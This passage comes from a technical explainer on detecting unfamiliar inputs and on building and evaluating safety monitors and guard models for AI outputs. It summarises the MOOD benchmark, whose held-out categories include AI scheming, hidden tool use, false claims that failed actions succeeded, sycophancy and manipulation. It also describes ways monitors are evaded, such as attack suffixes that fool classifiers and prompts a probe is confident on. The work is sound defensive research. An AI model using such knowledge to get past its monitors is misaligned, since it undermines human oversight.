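Without such a correction, the Mahalanobis distance can perform much worse than confidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested both on a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The distance had an average AUROC of 0.62 across five sets of unfamiliar pictures, and MSP had 0.82. But on ImageNet-O, the set where MSP did worst, the distance scored 0.71 and MSP 0.62.

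### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several networks trained on the same data may agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones, because nothing in training settled how they should respond. Entropy can separate this disagreement from uncertainty that all the networks share:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks, $p_m$ is the set of class probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $H$ is the entropy. Take two networks that label replies as safe or unsafe:

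| Reply | Network A: safe | Network B: safe | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline but familiar | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.64 |

Either network alone would have a confidence of 0.99 on the unfamiliar reply, so MSP from one network would miss it. The average flags both replies, and the disagreement measure shows that the networks differ only on the second.

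The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Li and colleagues point out that more training data should make the networks agree more on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. With unlimited data the disagreement would disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They showed the trend in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that estimates the spread of possible last layers. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

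### Perplexity

For text, a developer can train a language model on ordinary conversations and measure how well it predicts a new one. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the *i*-th of $n$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and less predictable text scores higher. Perplexity covers the whole wording of a text, whereas a guard model's confidence concerns only its verdict.

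Because perplexity is an average, a short anomaly in a long text has little effect. If 95 tokens in a 100-token text have a probability of 0.5 and the other five have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 2.7. If 40 tokens have a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.5, it is 3.8, although no token is nearly as improbable as those five. Repetition loops lower the perplexity.

A more basic objection applies to any score based on how probable an input is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input came from a different source depends on a ratio:

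$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

Perplexity estimates only $p(x)$. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learned how common each breed is would assign any one dog about 1/100 the probability of any one cat, even though both are familiar. A text can likewise be improbable because it contains an unusual name. LLaDA-Guard avoids part of this problem by comparing a text's probability under two labels, which cancels the effect of a rare name that is equally improbable under both.

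Li and colleagues found that an image generator's estimate of how well pictures fit its training data failed badly at detecting textures. They also found that a model of ImageNet features got better at detecting unfamiliar classes when they made it fit its training data less well.

### CORE

In March 2026, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, proposed a score that combines energy with information the last layer largely ignores. They split an input's features into two parts. If $w$ is the list of weights for the predicted class, then

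$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The first part alone determines the logit of the predicted class, though the remainder can affect the logits of other classes. Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of familiar inputs of the same class tend to point in a similar direction.

Suppose the weights for cat are (1, 0, 0), a real cat has the features (3, 2, 0) and an airplane has (3, 0, 2). The logit for cat is 3 in both cases. The remainders are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If the remainders of cats in the training data point in the direction (0, 1, 0) on average, the cosine similarity with that direction is 1 for the cat and 0 for the airplane.

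CORE adds this similarity to the negative of the energy, after putting both on the same scale. A low value of either can mark the input as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues compared it with 16 other scores on three convolutional networks and two transformers, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as training data. Averaged over these five settings, CORE had the highest AUROC, 0.849, or 84.9%. The table shows some of the comparisons:

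| Score | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC in any setting | Unfamiliar inputs accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.792 | 0.744 | 71% |
| Energy | 0.806 | 0.772 | 66% |
| Largest logit | 0.810 | 0.772 | 67% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.727 | 0.448 | 76% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.745 | 0.636 | 78% |
| Mahalanobis with rescaled features | 0.836 | 0.809 | 62% |
| CORE | 0.849 | 0.808 | 59% |

CORE's average is clearly higher than MSP's, but only 0.013 higher than that of the rescaled Mahalanobis distance, whose worst result was slightly better than CORE's. With the usual threshold, CORE still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar pictures.

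The comparison put the nearest-neighbour method at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where every method that needs training examples got only about 13 per class. That is plenty for estimating an average direction but leaves few neighbours to search. With the full training set, the nearest-neighbour AUROC on one transformer rose from 0.448 to 0.778. CORE still came first on ImageNet when every method had all the data.

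The two parts of CORE complement each other. Energy alone averaged 0.806 and the remainder alone 0.813, and their sum beat both in all five settings. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the parts being at right angles, which they say makes their failures approximately independent. But right angles don't guarantee independence, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.30 and 0.40 in the cases the team examined.

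CORE was weaker when the unfamiliar pictures closely resembled the training data. When a CIFAR-100 network was shown CIFAR-10 pictures, CORE's AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.792 for energy alone. Yang and colleagues explain that the remainders of such pictures point in much the same direction as those of familiar pictures. A malformed hand could cause the same problem because it is so similar to a normal one, but the researchers did not test malformed objects.

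### Tests of the usual remedies

CORE's results are relevant to a wider dispute about whether better scores can solve the problem. Li and colleagues, who tested several popular remedies, argue that better scores can't solve it if the classifier trains only on known classes.

Their simplest hybrid added MSP to the Mahalanobis distance. It helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage over its two components on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. CORE shows that a better-designed hybrid can improve the average, but it doesn't refute the main objection, which is that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, every score computed from those features will be the same.

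Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar pictures to the training data, which changes the features the network learns. On a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection of most other unfamiliar classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also caused the accuracy loss of more than 10% mentioned earlier, which extended to pictures of the ten familiar classes from other sources. A monitor built this way might catch more unfamiliar inputs but make more errors on ordinary ones that are blurred.

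Detection can improve greatly when the training outliers are broad enough. In the 2020 energy experiments, training a CIFAR-10 network on a huge collection of web images reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures it accepted from 51% to 9% with outlier exposure, and to 3% with an energy-based version. Those figures don't measure accuracy on altered pictures, where Li and colleagues found the damage.

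Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but was unreliable with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Classifiers trained on image defects do better because their developers know roughly what kinds of defect to collect.

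Performance improved slowly with model size. Even with the largest model tested, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the improvement from pretraining may also come from earlier exposure, since several of the best models had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures.

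### The practical case

These results rule out a general solution, but an engineer may need only a score that catches some additional failures without unacceptable drawbacks. Many of the best models were pretrained at large scale on data that may not be public, so retraining them to improve detection is seldom feasible. Müller and Hein say this is why practitioners most often use simple scores that can be applied to a finished network.

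Such scores can also take very little memory and computation. For ImageNet, CORE needs about 8 MB of stored numbers and a few extra calculations per picture, while a competing method that searches the full training set for neighbours needs about 10 GB.

The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* defends these detectors as a way to verify a network's behavior while it runs, rather than to recognize new classes. This fits the conclusion of Guérin and colleagues that monitors should catch errors. On this view, a detector that often fails to recognize new classes can still be worth having if it catches errors that other checks miss.

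### The MOOD benchmark

Guard models are a good test of the practical case because they are most likely to fail on misbehavior their developers did not foresee. Such misbehavior is hard to find because existing guards have been trained on vast collections of safety data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (May 2026) avoided this problem by training their own guards on a restricted dataset. They call their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

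The guards trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from an existing dataset, and a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. The training data deliberately left out seven kinds of misbehavior, which form the test sets:

- **Jailbreaks:** harmful replies to jailbreak prompts.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant claims that a failed action succeeded, or pretends to have a tool that doesn't exist.
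- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to send a user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

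In the last three sets, the prompts resemble the training data and only the replies are unusual. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each kind of misbehavior. The model found few matches, and the researchers attributed most of these to its errors.

They measured recall, the share of bad conversations a monitor flags, with the threshold set so that it also flags 1% of safe conversations like those in training. To add an OOD detector to a guard, they used a weighted sum:

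$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ was the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven new kinds were not used to choose it. One detector measured a new conversation's perplexity under a language model trained on the safe conversations. The other measured the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's internal activations for a new conversation and those for safe training conversations.

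### What the added detectors caught

These are the recall figures for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
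| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that distance and perplexity raised average recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, on which the guard already did well. On the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39% with both detectors, a slightly larger gain but a lower final level.

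Most of the improvement came from detecting jailbreaks and scheming. Every version missed more than 90% of the conversations with missing tools, hidden tool use or insecure code. These detectors would have added almost nothing for a service whose main risk is an agent that misuses its tools.

The perplexity results fit the earlier point about averages. A flattering reply contains many unusual words, but a lie about a failed action may take only a few tokens in a long, otherwise normal conversation. Distance gave larger relative gains on conversations, such as those about tools and code, whose activations lay far from the line between familiar safe and unsafe ones. But the guard's recall there was so low that even these gains left nearly all the unsafe conversations undetected.

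An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than one guard, at 37.1%, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Feng and colleagues also asked a language model to rate its own uncertainty about each conversation. These ratings caught only 10.3% by themselves, but adding them to the guard raised recall to 41.2%.

The comparison with larger guards used Qwen2.5 models. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 29.3%. Adding both detectors raised this to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard about 20 times larger, with 32 billion parameters. The small guard with detectors caught more of the scheming conversations than the large guard (43% compared with 25%) but fewer of the controlling ones (74% compared with 86%).

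The gain was smaller in some settings. With Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, although adding distance alone raised it to 43.0%. For the 9B guard, the gain from both detectors shrank to about 2 points when Feng and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations.

More varied training data might reduce the need for detectors. Feng and colleagues trained the 9B guard on six of the seven new kinds of misbehavior and tested it on the remaining one. Recall rose from 37% to 82% on scheming and from 3% to 41% on hidden tool use, much larger gains than the detectors gave.

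Some of that improvement could come from similarities between the test sets, so they also took six guards, each trained on a single extra kind, and counted every conversation that at least one of them caught. Together, the six caught 58% of the scheming and 24% of the hidden tool use, which suggests that variety itself helped there. On jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling, the guard with more varied training did no better than the six combined. However, the comparison favors the six, because each could raise false alarms on a different 1% of safe conversations.

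### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. Feng and colleagues tested harmless but unfamiliar conversations by translating 500 safe ones into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%.

If 5% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili and the rest resembled the training data, the guard with the distance detector would flag nearly all the Swahili conversations. It would flag almost 6% of harmless conversations overall, about six times the intended rate.

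Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on misbehavior stayed at 44.8%. Developers could do the same for other kinds of harmless input as they appear, but each new kind may cause many false alarms before someone corrects the detector.

MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the guard's perfect record on the harmless ones could mean that it judged them correctly or that it rarely flags anything in Swahili. The test also can't show whether the corrected detector would still catch a harmful reply in that language.

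## Using confidence in an automated output monitor

How useful a monitor's decisions are depends on how common flaws are as well as on the quality of its classifier's scores. Low confidence is a reasonable cue to recheck an output, but a monitor that rechecks only low-confidence outputs will pass every flawed one that its classifier labels sound with high confidence.

### Pass, block or escalate

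In a simple monitor, a classifier gives each output a verdict and a confidence score, which together determine how the output is handled. With a guard model as the classifier, the monitor might block replies labeled unsafe with at least 80% confidence, pass replies labeled safe with at least 80% confidence, and escalate the rest to a person or a stronger model.

Here is what this rule would do with ten harmful replies:

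| Probability of "unsafe" | Verdict | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.91, 0.84 | Unsafe | 0.84 to 0.97 | Block |
| 0.70, 0.55 | Unsafe | 0.55 to 0.70 | Escalate |
| 0.45, 0.30 | Safe | 0.55 to 0.70 | Escalate |
| 0.12, 0.04, 0.01 | Safe | 0.88 to 0.99 | Pass |

Escalation gives the monitor a second chance to catch the replies scored 0.45 and 0.30, which the guard wrongly called safe. Both are near the decision boundary, where the verdict changes. The last three replies get through. Requiring 90% confidence would also escalate the one at 0.12, but escalating the one at 0.01 would mean escalating nearly every reply the guard calls safe. Calibration also tends to deteriorate when the data change, so the 80% cutoff may stop corresponding to 80% accuracy.

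### What a flag is worth when flaws are rare

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 0.1% are flawed, and its monitor's threshold passes 95% of sound outputs and 60% of flawed ones. These pass rates are close to what MSP achieved with unfamiliar objects in the food-sorting tests. The monitor flags 49,950 of the 999,000 sound outputs (5%) and 400 of the 1,000 flawed ones (40%). Only 400 of its 50,350 flags, or 0.8%, are correct.

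If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are flawed, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ the share of sound outputs that it flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the same monitor and threshold, the result is very different if 5% of outputs are flawed:

| | 0.1% flawed | 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged | 400 | 20,000 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 49,950 | 47,500 |
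| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Flawed outputs passed | 600 | 30,000 |

The AUROC is the same in both columns, so it can't tell an operator which of these situations to expect.

Even at a flaw rate of 0.1%, flaws are about eight times as common among flagged outputs as in the whole stream. But at one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to check them all, or roughly two hours for each flaw found. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the monitor could flag only 0.04% of sound outputs instead of 5%. In practice, such a strict threshold would also lower recall.

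A second automated check can shrink the queue. If it clears 95% of the sound outputs in the queue and keeps 80% of the flawed ones, about 2,500 sound outputs and 320 flawed ones remain, and 11% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the second check doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The second check also can't recover the 600 flawed outputs that the first check passed.

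### When a classifier hesitates

Escalation is worthwhile only if the classifier's low-confidence judgments are more likely to be wrong. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which start with a blank reply and fill it in over many steps. The first check is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations at each step and judges whether the user's prompt is harmful.

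The probe's output at each step is a number whose sign gives the verdict and whose size shows how far the input is from the decision boundary. A step counts as hesitant if this number is close to zero. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, the outputs 2.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 include three hesitant steps. If the number of hesitant steps exceeds a limit, the monitor sends the prompt to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch of steps where the hesitation occurred. Otherwise, the final verdict is a majority vote over all the steps.

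Hesitation predicted mistakes. The linear probe's F1 score was 10 to 14 points lower (out of 100) on prompts with at least one hesitant step than on prompts with none. The score fell steadily as the number of hesitant steps grew, and in one comparison the gap between the prompts with the fewest and the most hesitant steps was about 30 points.

The probe's own uncertainty was also a better basis for choosing which prompts to escalate than the language model's uncertainty about its next words. When the monitor escalated half the prompts based on the probe's uncertainty, the larger probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on them than the linear probe. When it chose them by token probabilities, the advantage was only about 7 points. This makes sense because a language model can give similar probabilities to several wordings of a refusal, even when the request is plainly harmful.

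For one of the four language models, the full system raised F1 from 87.6 to 89.5 on a dataset with many deliberately deceptive prompts, and from 76.6 to 90.3 on prompts from real users. Escalation explains only part of these gains. A larger probe applied to every prompt reached 87.1 on the real prompts, and Liu and colleagues also improved results by training the second probe only on low-confidence cases. Escalation mainly saved computation, since most prompts never reached the larger probe.

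Performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar data. Systems trained on the deceptive prompts scored 72 to 75 on the real ones, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 with the same training scored 80. An attacker could also look for prompts on which the linear probe is confident, because the system would not pass them to the larger probe.

### Mistakes behind confident verdicts

To catch a classifier's confident mistakes, a monitor needs information that the confidence score leaves out. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. This model takes the guard's internal activations as input, which may still contain evidence that the guard didn't use in its verdict.

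The monitor can make two kinds of error: labelling harmful output "safe" or blocking harmless output as "unsafe". It therefore uses a separate linear probe for each verdict, trained on examples labelled according to the operator's written policy. If the probability estimated by the probe that the verdict is correct is below one half, the monitor reverses the verdict. In all 60 paired comparisons, separate probes matched the policy more often than a single shared one.

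They tested three guards on two datasets of prompts and replies, and they also built a version that saw only the guard's score. The last two columns show how many of the unsafe items that the guard had passed were caught by each version:

| Dataset | Guard | Verdicts matching the policy | Caught using activations | Caught using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 22.4% |
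| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 5.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 9.9% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.1% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 44.5% |

For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the score revealed few of the missed items. Sandoval and Topcu explain that these items were confidently judged "safe", so their scores looked much like those of harmless items. The activations still distinguished many of them from harmless ones. Beaver's score was more informative, perhaps because it is a continuous measure of harm instead of the probability of a word.

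Some of these "missed" items were not errors by the guard's own standards. The policy also prohibited replies that merely agree to help with a harmful request, which Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had never been trained to flag. The second model was therefore both introducing a new policy to the guard and detecting its mistakes.

GPT-5-Nano, a language model, produced the labels by applying the written policy. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 92% of the time on one dataset and 93% on the other. When accuracy was measured against the human labels instead, correcting the verdicts raised it in four of the six cases and lowered it in two. The largest drop was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%.

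Correction can also cause more false alarms. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of harmless items blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. In a stream of a million outputs, of which 0.1% are flawed, an increase of that size would block about 70,000 additional sound outputs. The increase was acceptable on a test set with many unsafe items, but it wouldn't be for most services. The method also requires access to the guard's activations and, in these tests, thousands of labelled examples.

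### Watching the whole stream

An operator who watches average confidence for changes in the stream can also compare the full pattern of scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores. For any score $x$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share among recent scores. The test uses the largest gap:

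$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 65% of recent ones are, the gap at 0.1 is 0.25, so $D$ is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold chosen from streams in which nothing changed.

Leong tested four safety classifiers on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so the remaining runs failed because an alarm came before the change or because the unchanged stream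 also set one off.

The 86.8% measures detection of changed scores, not of lost accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would still set off the alarm.

Conversely, the monitor can miss an attack because the attack fools the classifier. In a small test, Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes that an attack program had optimized to make one classifier call harmful requests safe. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs with that classifier, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

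The false alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when the harmless traffic included creative writing, code and long conversations. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered it to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs reference data from the service's own traffic, and may need to adjust the threshold again when the service adds a product feature or gains a new group of users.

This test probably can't detect rare flaws. In Leong's simulations, at least 20% of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% change, but it took about 930 prompts. A flaw rate of 0.1% is far below either limit. CUSUM's reliability on mixed traffic is also uncertain, since its false alarm rate was about 7% in one run and close to 100% in another.

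Sandoval and Topcu built a similar alarm from learned estimates of whether each verdict is correct. In each run, they slowly added one new category of harmful material to a stream, up to 30% of the items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the stream. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the guard's ordinary scores also detected the change in all 100, but slightly later, at 13.4%. On 90 unchanged streams, Sandoval and Topcu's method raised 14 false alarms and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised none.

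This kind of alarm can at least tell an operator when to collect new labels. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled a fresh sample, typically of 600 outputs, and retrained their probes. This restored performance to near its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. But in two longer experiments that introduced several categories one after another, the last category set off no alarm, so an operator would not have collected new labels or learned whether that category was causing harm.

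### When the monitor returns no score

Some changes in the scores come from the monitoring software. Leong asked language models to rate the danger of a prompt from 0 to 1 and limited each reply to 16 tokens. Reasoning models used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned empty replies, which the software recorded as 1.0, the most dangerous score. These models therefore appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous.

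Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, gave no valid scores for 100 prompts at that token limit. If the software had treated their empty replies as scores of 0 rather than as invalid, it would have passed every harmful prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, the models gave valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

A token limit that works for harmless prompts may be too low for harmful ones. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with attack suffixes. The harmful prompts were also longer, so length may explain part of the difference. The monitor should record an empty reply as a failure and escalate the output, because assigning a default score instead would make the failure look like a confident verdict.

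### What conformal methods promise

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied one of them, conformal risk control, to monitors that raise an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To limit false alarms to a share $\epsilon$ of safe outputs, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

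$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of safe examples and $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of them that would set off the alarm. With 999 safe examples and a target of 5%, at most 49 may fall below the threshold, because (49 + 1) / 1,000 is exactly 0.05. Averaged over the sets of examples that the developer might have drawn, the false alarm rate on future safe outputs is then at most 5%. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for nearly every such set, but it usually requires a more cautious threshold.

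This guarantee covers only false alarms. The monitor in the base-rate example could meet it and still raise 49,950 false alarms while missing 600 of the 1,000 flawed outputs. A developer can instead set the threshold to limit missed flaws, but then the false alarm rate may be very high.

The score a monitor uses affects how many flaws it catches at a given false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. One came from a separate model trained to judge each step, and the other was the lowest token probability in the step. Both had the same false alarm guarantee. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors using the trained model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities caught about half.

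The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and the future outputs are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A new generator, a new group of users or an attack can break this assumption.

Leong used conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one, to measure the effect of paraphrasing. The monitor can act on a set containing only "safe" or only "unsafe", and it escalates a set that contains both labels or neither. The sets were supposed to contain the right label 90% of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, this rate fell from 91% to about 40% for one classifier and from 89% to about 18% for Llama Guard 3.

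Part of the drop comes from the test's design. The thresholds came from harmless prompts only, while all the new prompts were labeled harmful, including some paraphrases that were actually refusals by the language model that wrote them. But a monitor tuned on a service's ordinary output could easily face a similar change.

Reweighting the old examples to match the new inputs restored 39 percentage points for the first classifier on the paraphrased prompts but almost nothing for the other three. Those three classifiers' internal features separated old prompts from new ones so completely that no old example looked relevant. Compressing the features to 32 numbers helped Llama Guard 3 regain 33 points on a set of jailbreaks.

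### Paying for labels

A guarantee can still hold after such changes if the monitor keeps obtaining correct labels. This is difficult because nobody normally checks the outputs it passes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right. For each case, the system either gives a set of labels as its verdict or requests the correct label.

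The system randomly selects which cases to have labeled. If it requests labels for one case in 100, each label can count for 100 cases, which gives an unbiased estimate of how well every possible threshold would have done. The system then favors thresholds that would have done well. Over $T$ cases, the expected share it requests labels for is $T^{-1/3}$. Coverage is the share of cases that get a set containing the right label, and its expected value falls short of a chosen target by at most a constant times $T^{-1/3}$.

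For a million outputs, $T^{-1/3}$ is 0.01, so the system would request about 10,000 labels. The guarantee holds even if the data change over time, provided the sequence of cases doesn't depend on the system's decisions. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who adjusts to those decisions.

However, meeting a coverage target guarantees little when flaws are rare, because a monitor that labels every output as sound would meet almost any target. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, the random sample of 10,000 labeled outputs would include only about ten flawed ones, too few to show which kinds of flaws the monitor misses.

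### Choosing the output with the best score

Some systems use best-of-$N$ selection, which means they generate $N$ answers and return the one that a classifier or reward model scores highest. This can improve quality, but it also favors answers that the scoring model overrates.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but has some feature that earns it the top score. A system that generates one answer will return such a mistake 0.1% of the time. If it generates $N$ answers, the chance that at least one of them is such a mistake is

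$$1 - 0.999^N$$

which is about 1% for 10 answers and 40% for 512. The scoring model is no worse than before, but the system now chooses its rare, confident mistakes far more often.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this effect with a small language model and a reward model trained to score the quality of answers. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

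They suggest that the reward model is reliable on typical answers but not on unusual ones, which become more likely to win as the number of answers grows. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for unusual answers:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{reward} - \lambda\, \lVert P - T \rVert^2$$

$T$ is a list of the reward model's internal features for the answer. $P$ is a second network's prediction of those features. This network trained only on typical answers, so it tends to make larger errors on unusual ones. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

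The accuracy with 512 answers was:

| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the second network had trained only on answers to the school problems. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, which shows that its highest scores had become misleading.

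In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution near the top of 1,000 answers, but the penalty moved it down to 996th. The researchers think this happened because the solution didn't follow the required format. A wrong answer in the usual format might well have kept its high rank. The penalty therefore removes one source of confident mistakes, but it doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

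The same effect applies to an output monitor when a service generates several replies and returns the one its guard rates safest. A high score on that reply is weaker evidence of safety than the same score on the only reply generated. An independent check not used in the selection would be more informative.

### What an operator should measure

An operator should measure the monitor's recall on real, labelled flaws, separately for each type, at a false alarm rate that reviewers can handle. If reviewers can check 2,000 flags for every million outputs and flaws are rare, the monitor can flag only about 0.2% of sound outputs. The operator should use recent sound outputs from the service, including unusual but harmless ones, to set the threshold for that rate, then run the labelled flaws through the monitor and count how many it flags.

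Separate figures matter because an average can hide very low recall in some categories. In the MOOD tests, recall averaged about 45% but was below 10% on hidden tool use and insecure code. A false alarm rate measured on one kind of traffic can be just as misleading, as the results on harmless Swahili conversations showed.

The labelled flaws can't all come from outputs that the monitor flagged. In the base-rate example, a team that checked only the flags would find only the 400 flaws that the monitor caught, and would calculate a recall of 100% when the true figure is 40%. Checking a random sample of passed outputs corrects this, but a sample of 10,000 would contain only about six flaws. Most operators will therefore also need flaws from user complaints, past incidents and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. These may be easier or harder to detect than the flaws that normally get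 through, so operators should report their source alongside the result.

Measured recall is less precise when the monitor is tested on fewer flaws. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 flaws of one type, its true recall is probably between 50% and 69%. If it catches 12 of 20, the range is 39% to 78%. The estimate also applies only to the generator that produced the flaws. HADM, for example, was much better at finding badly drawn hands in pictures from SDXL than in those from DALL-E 3. An operator who switches generators therefore needs to collect new flaws and measure recall again.
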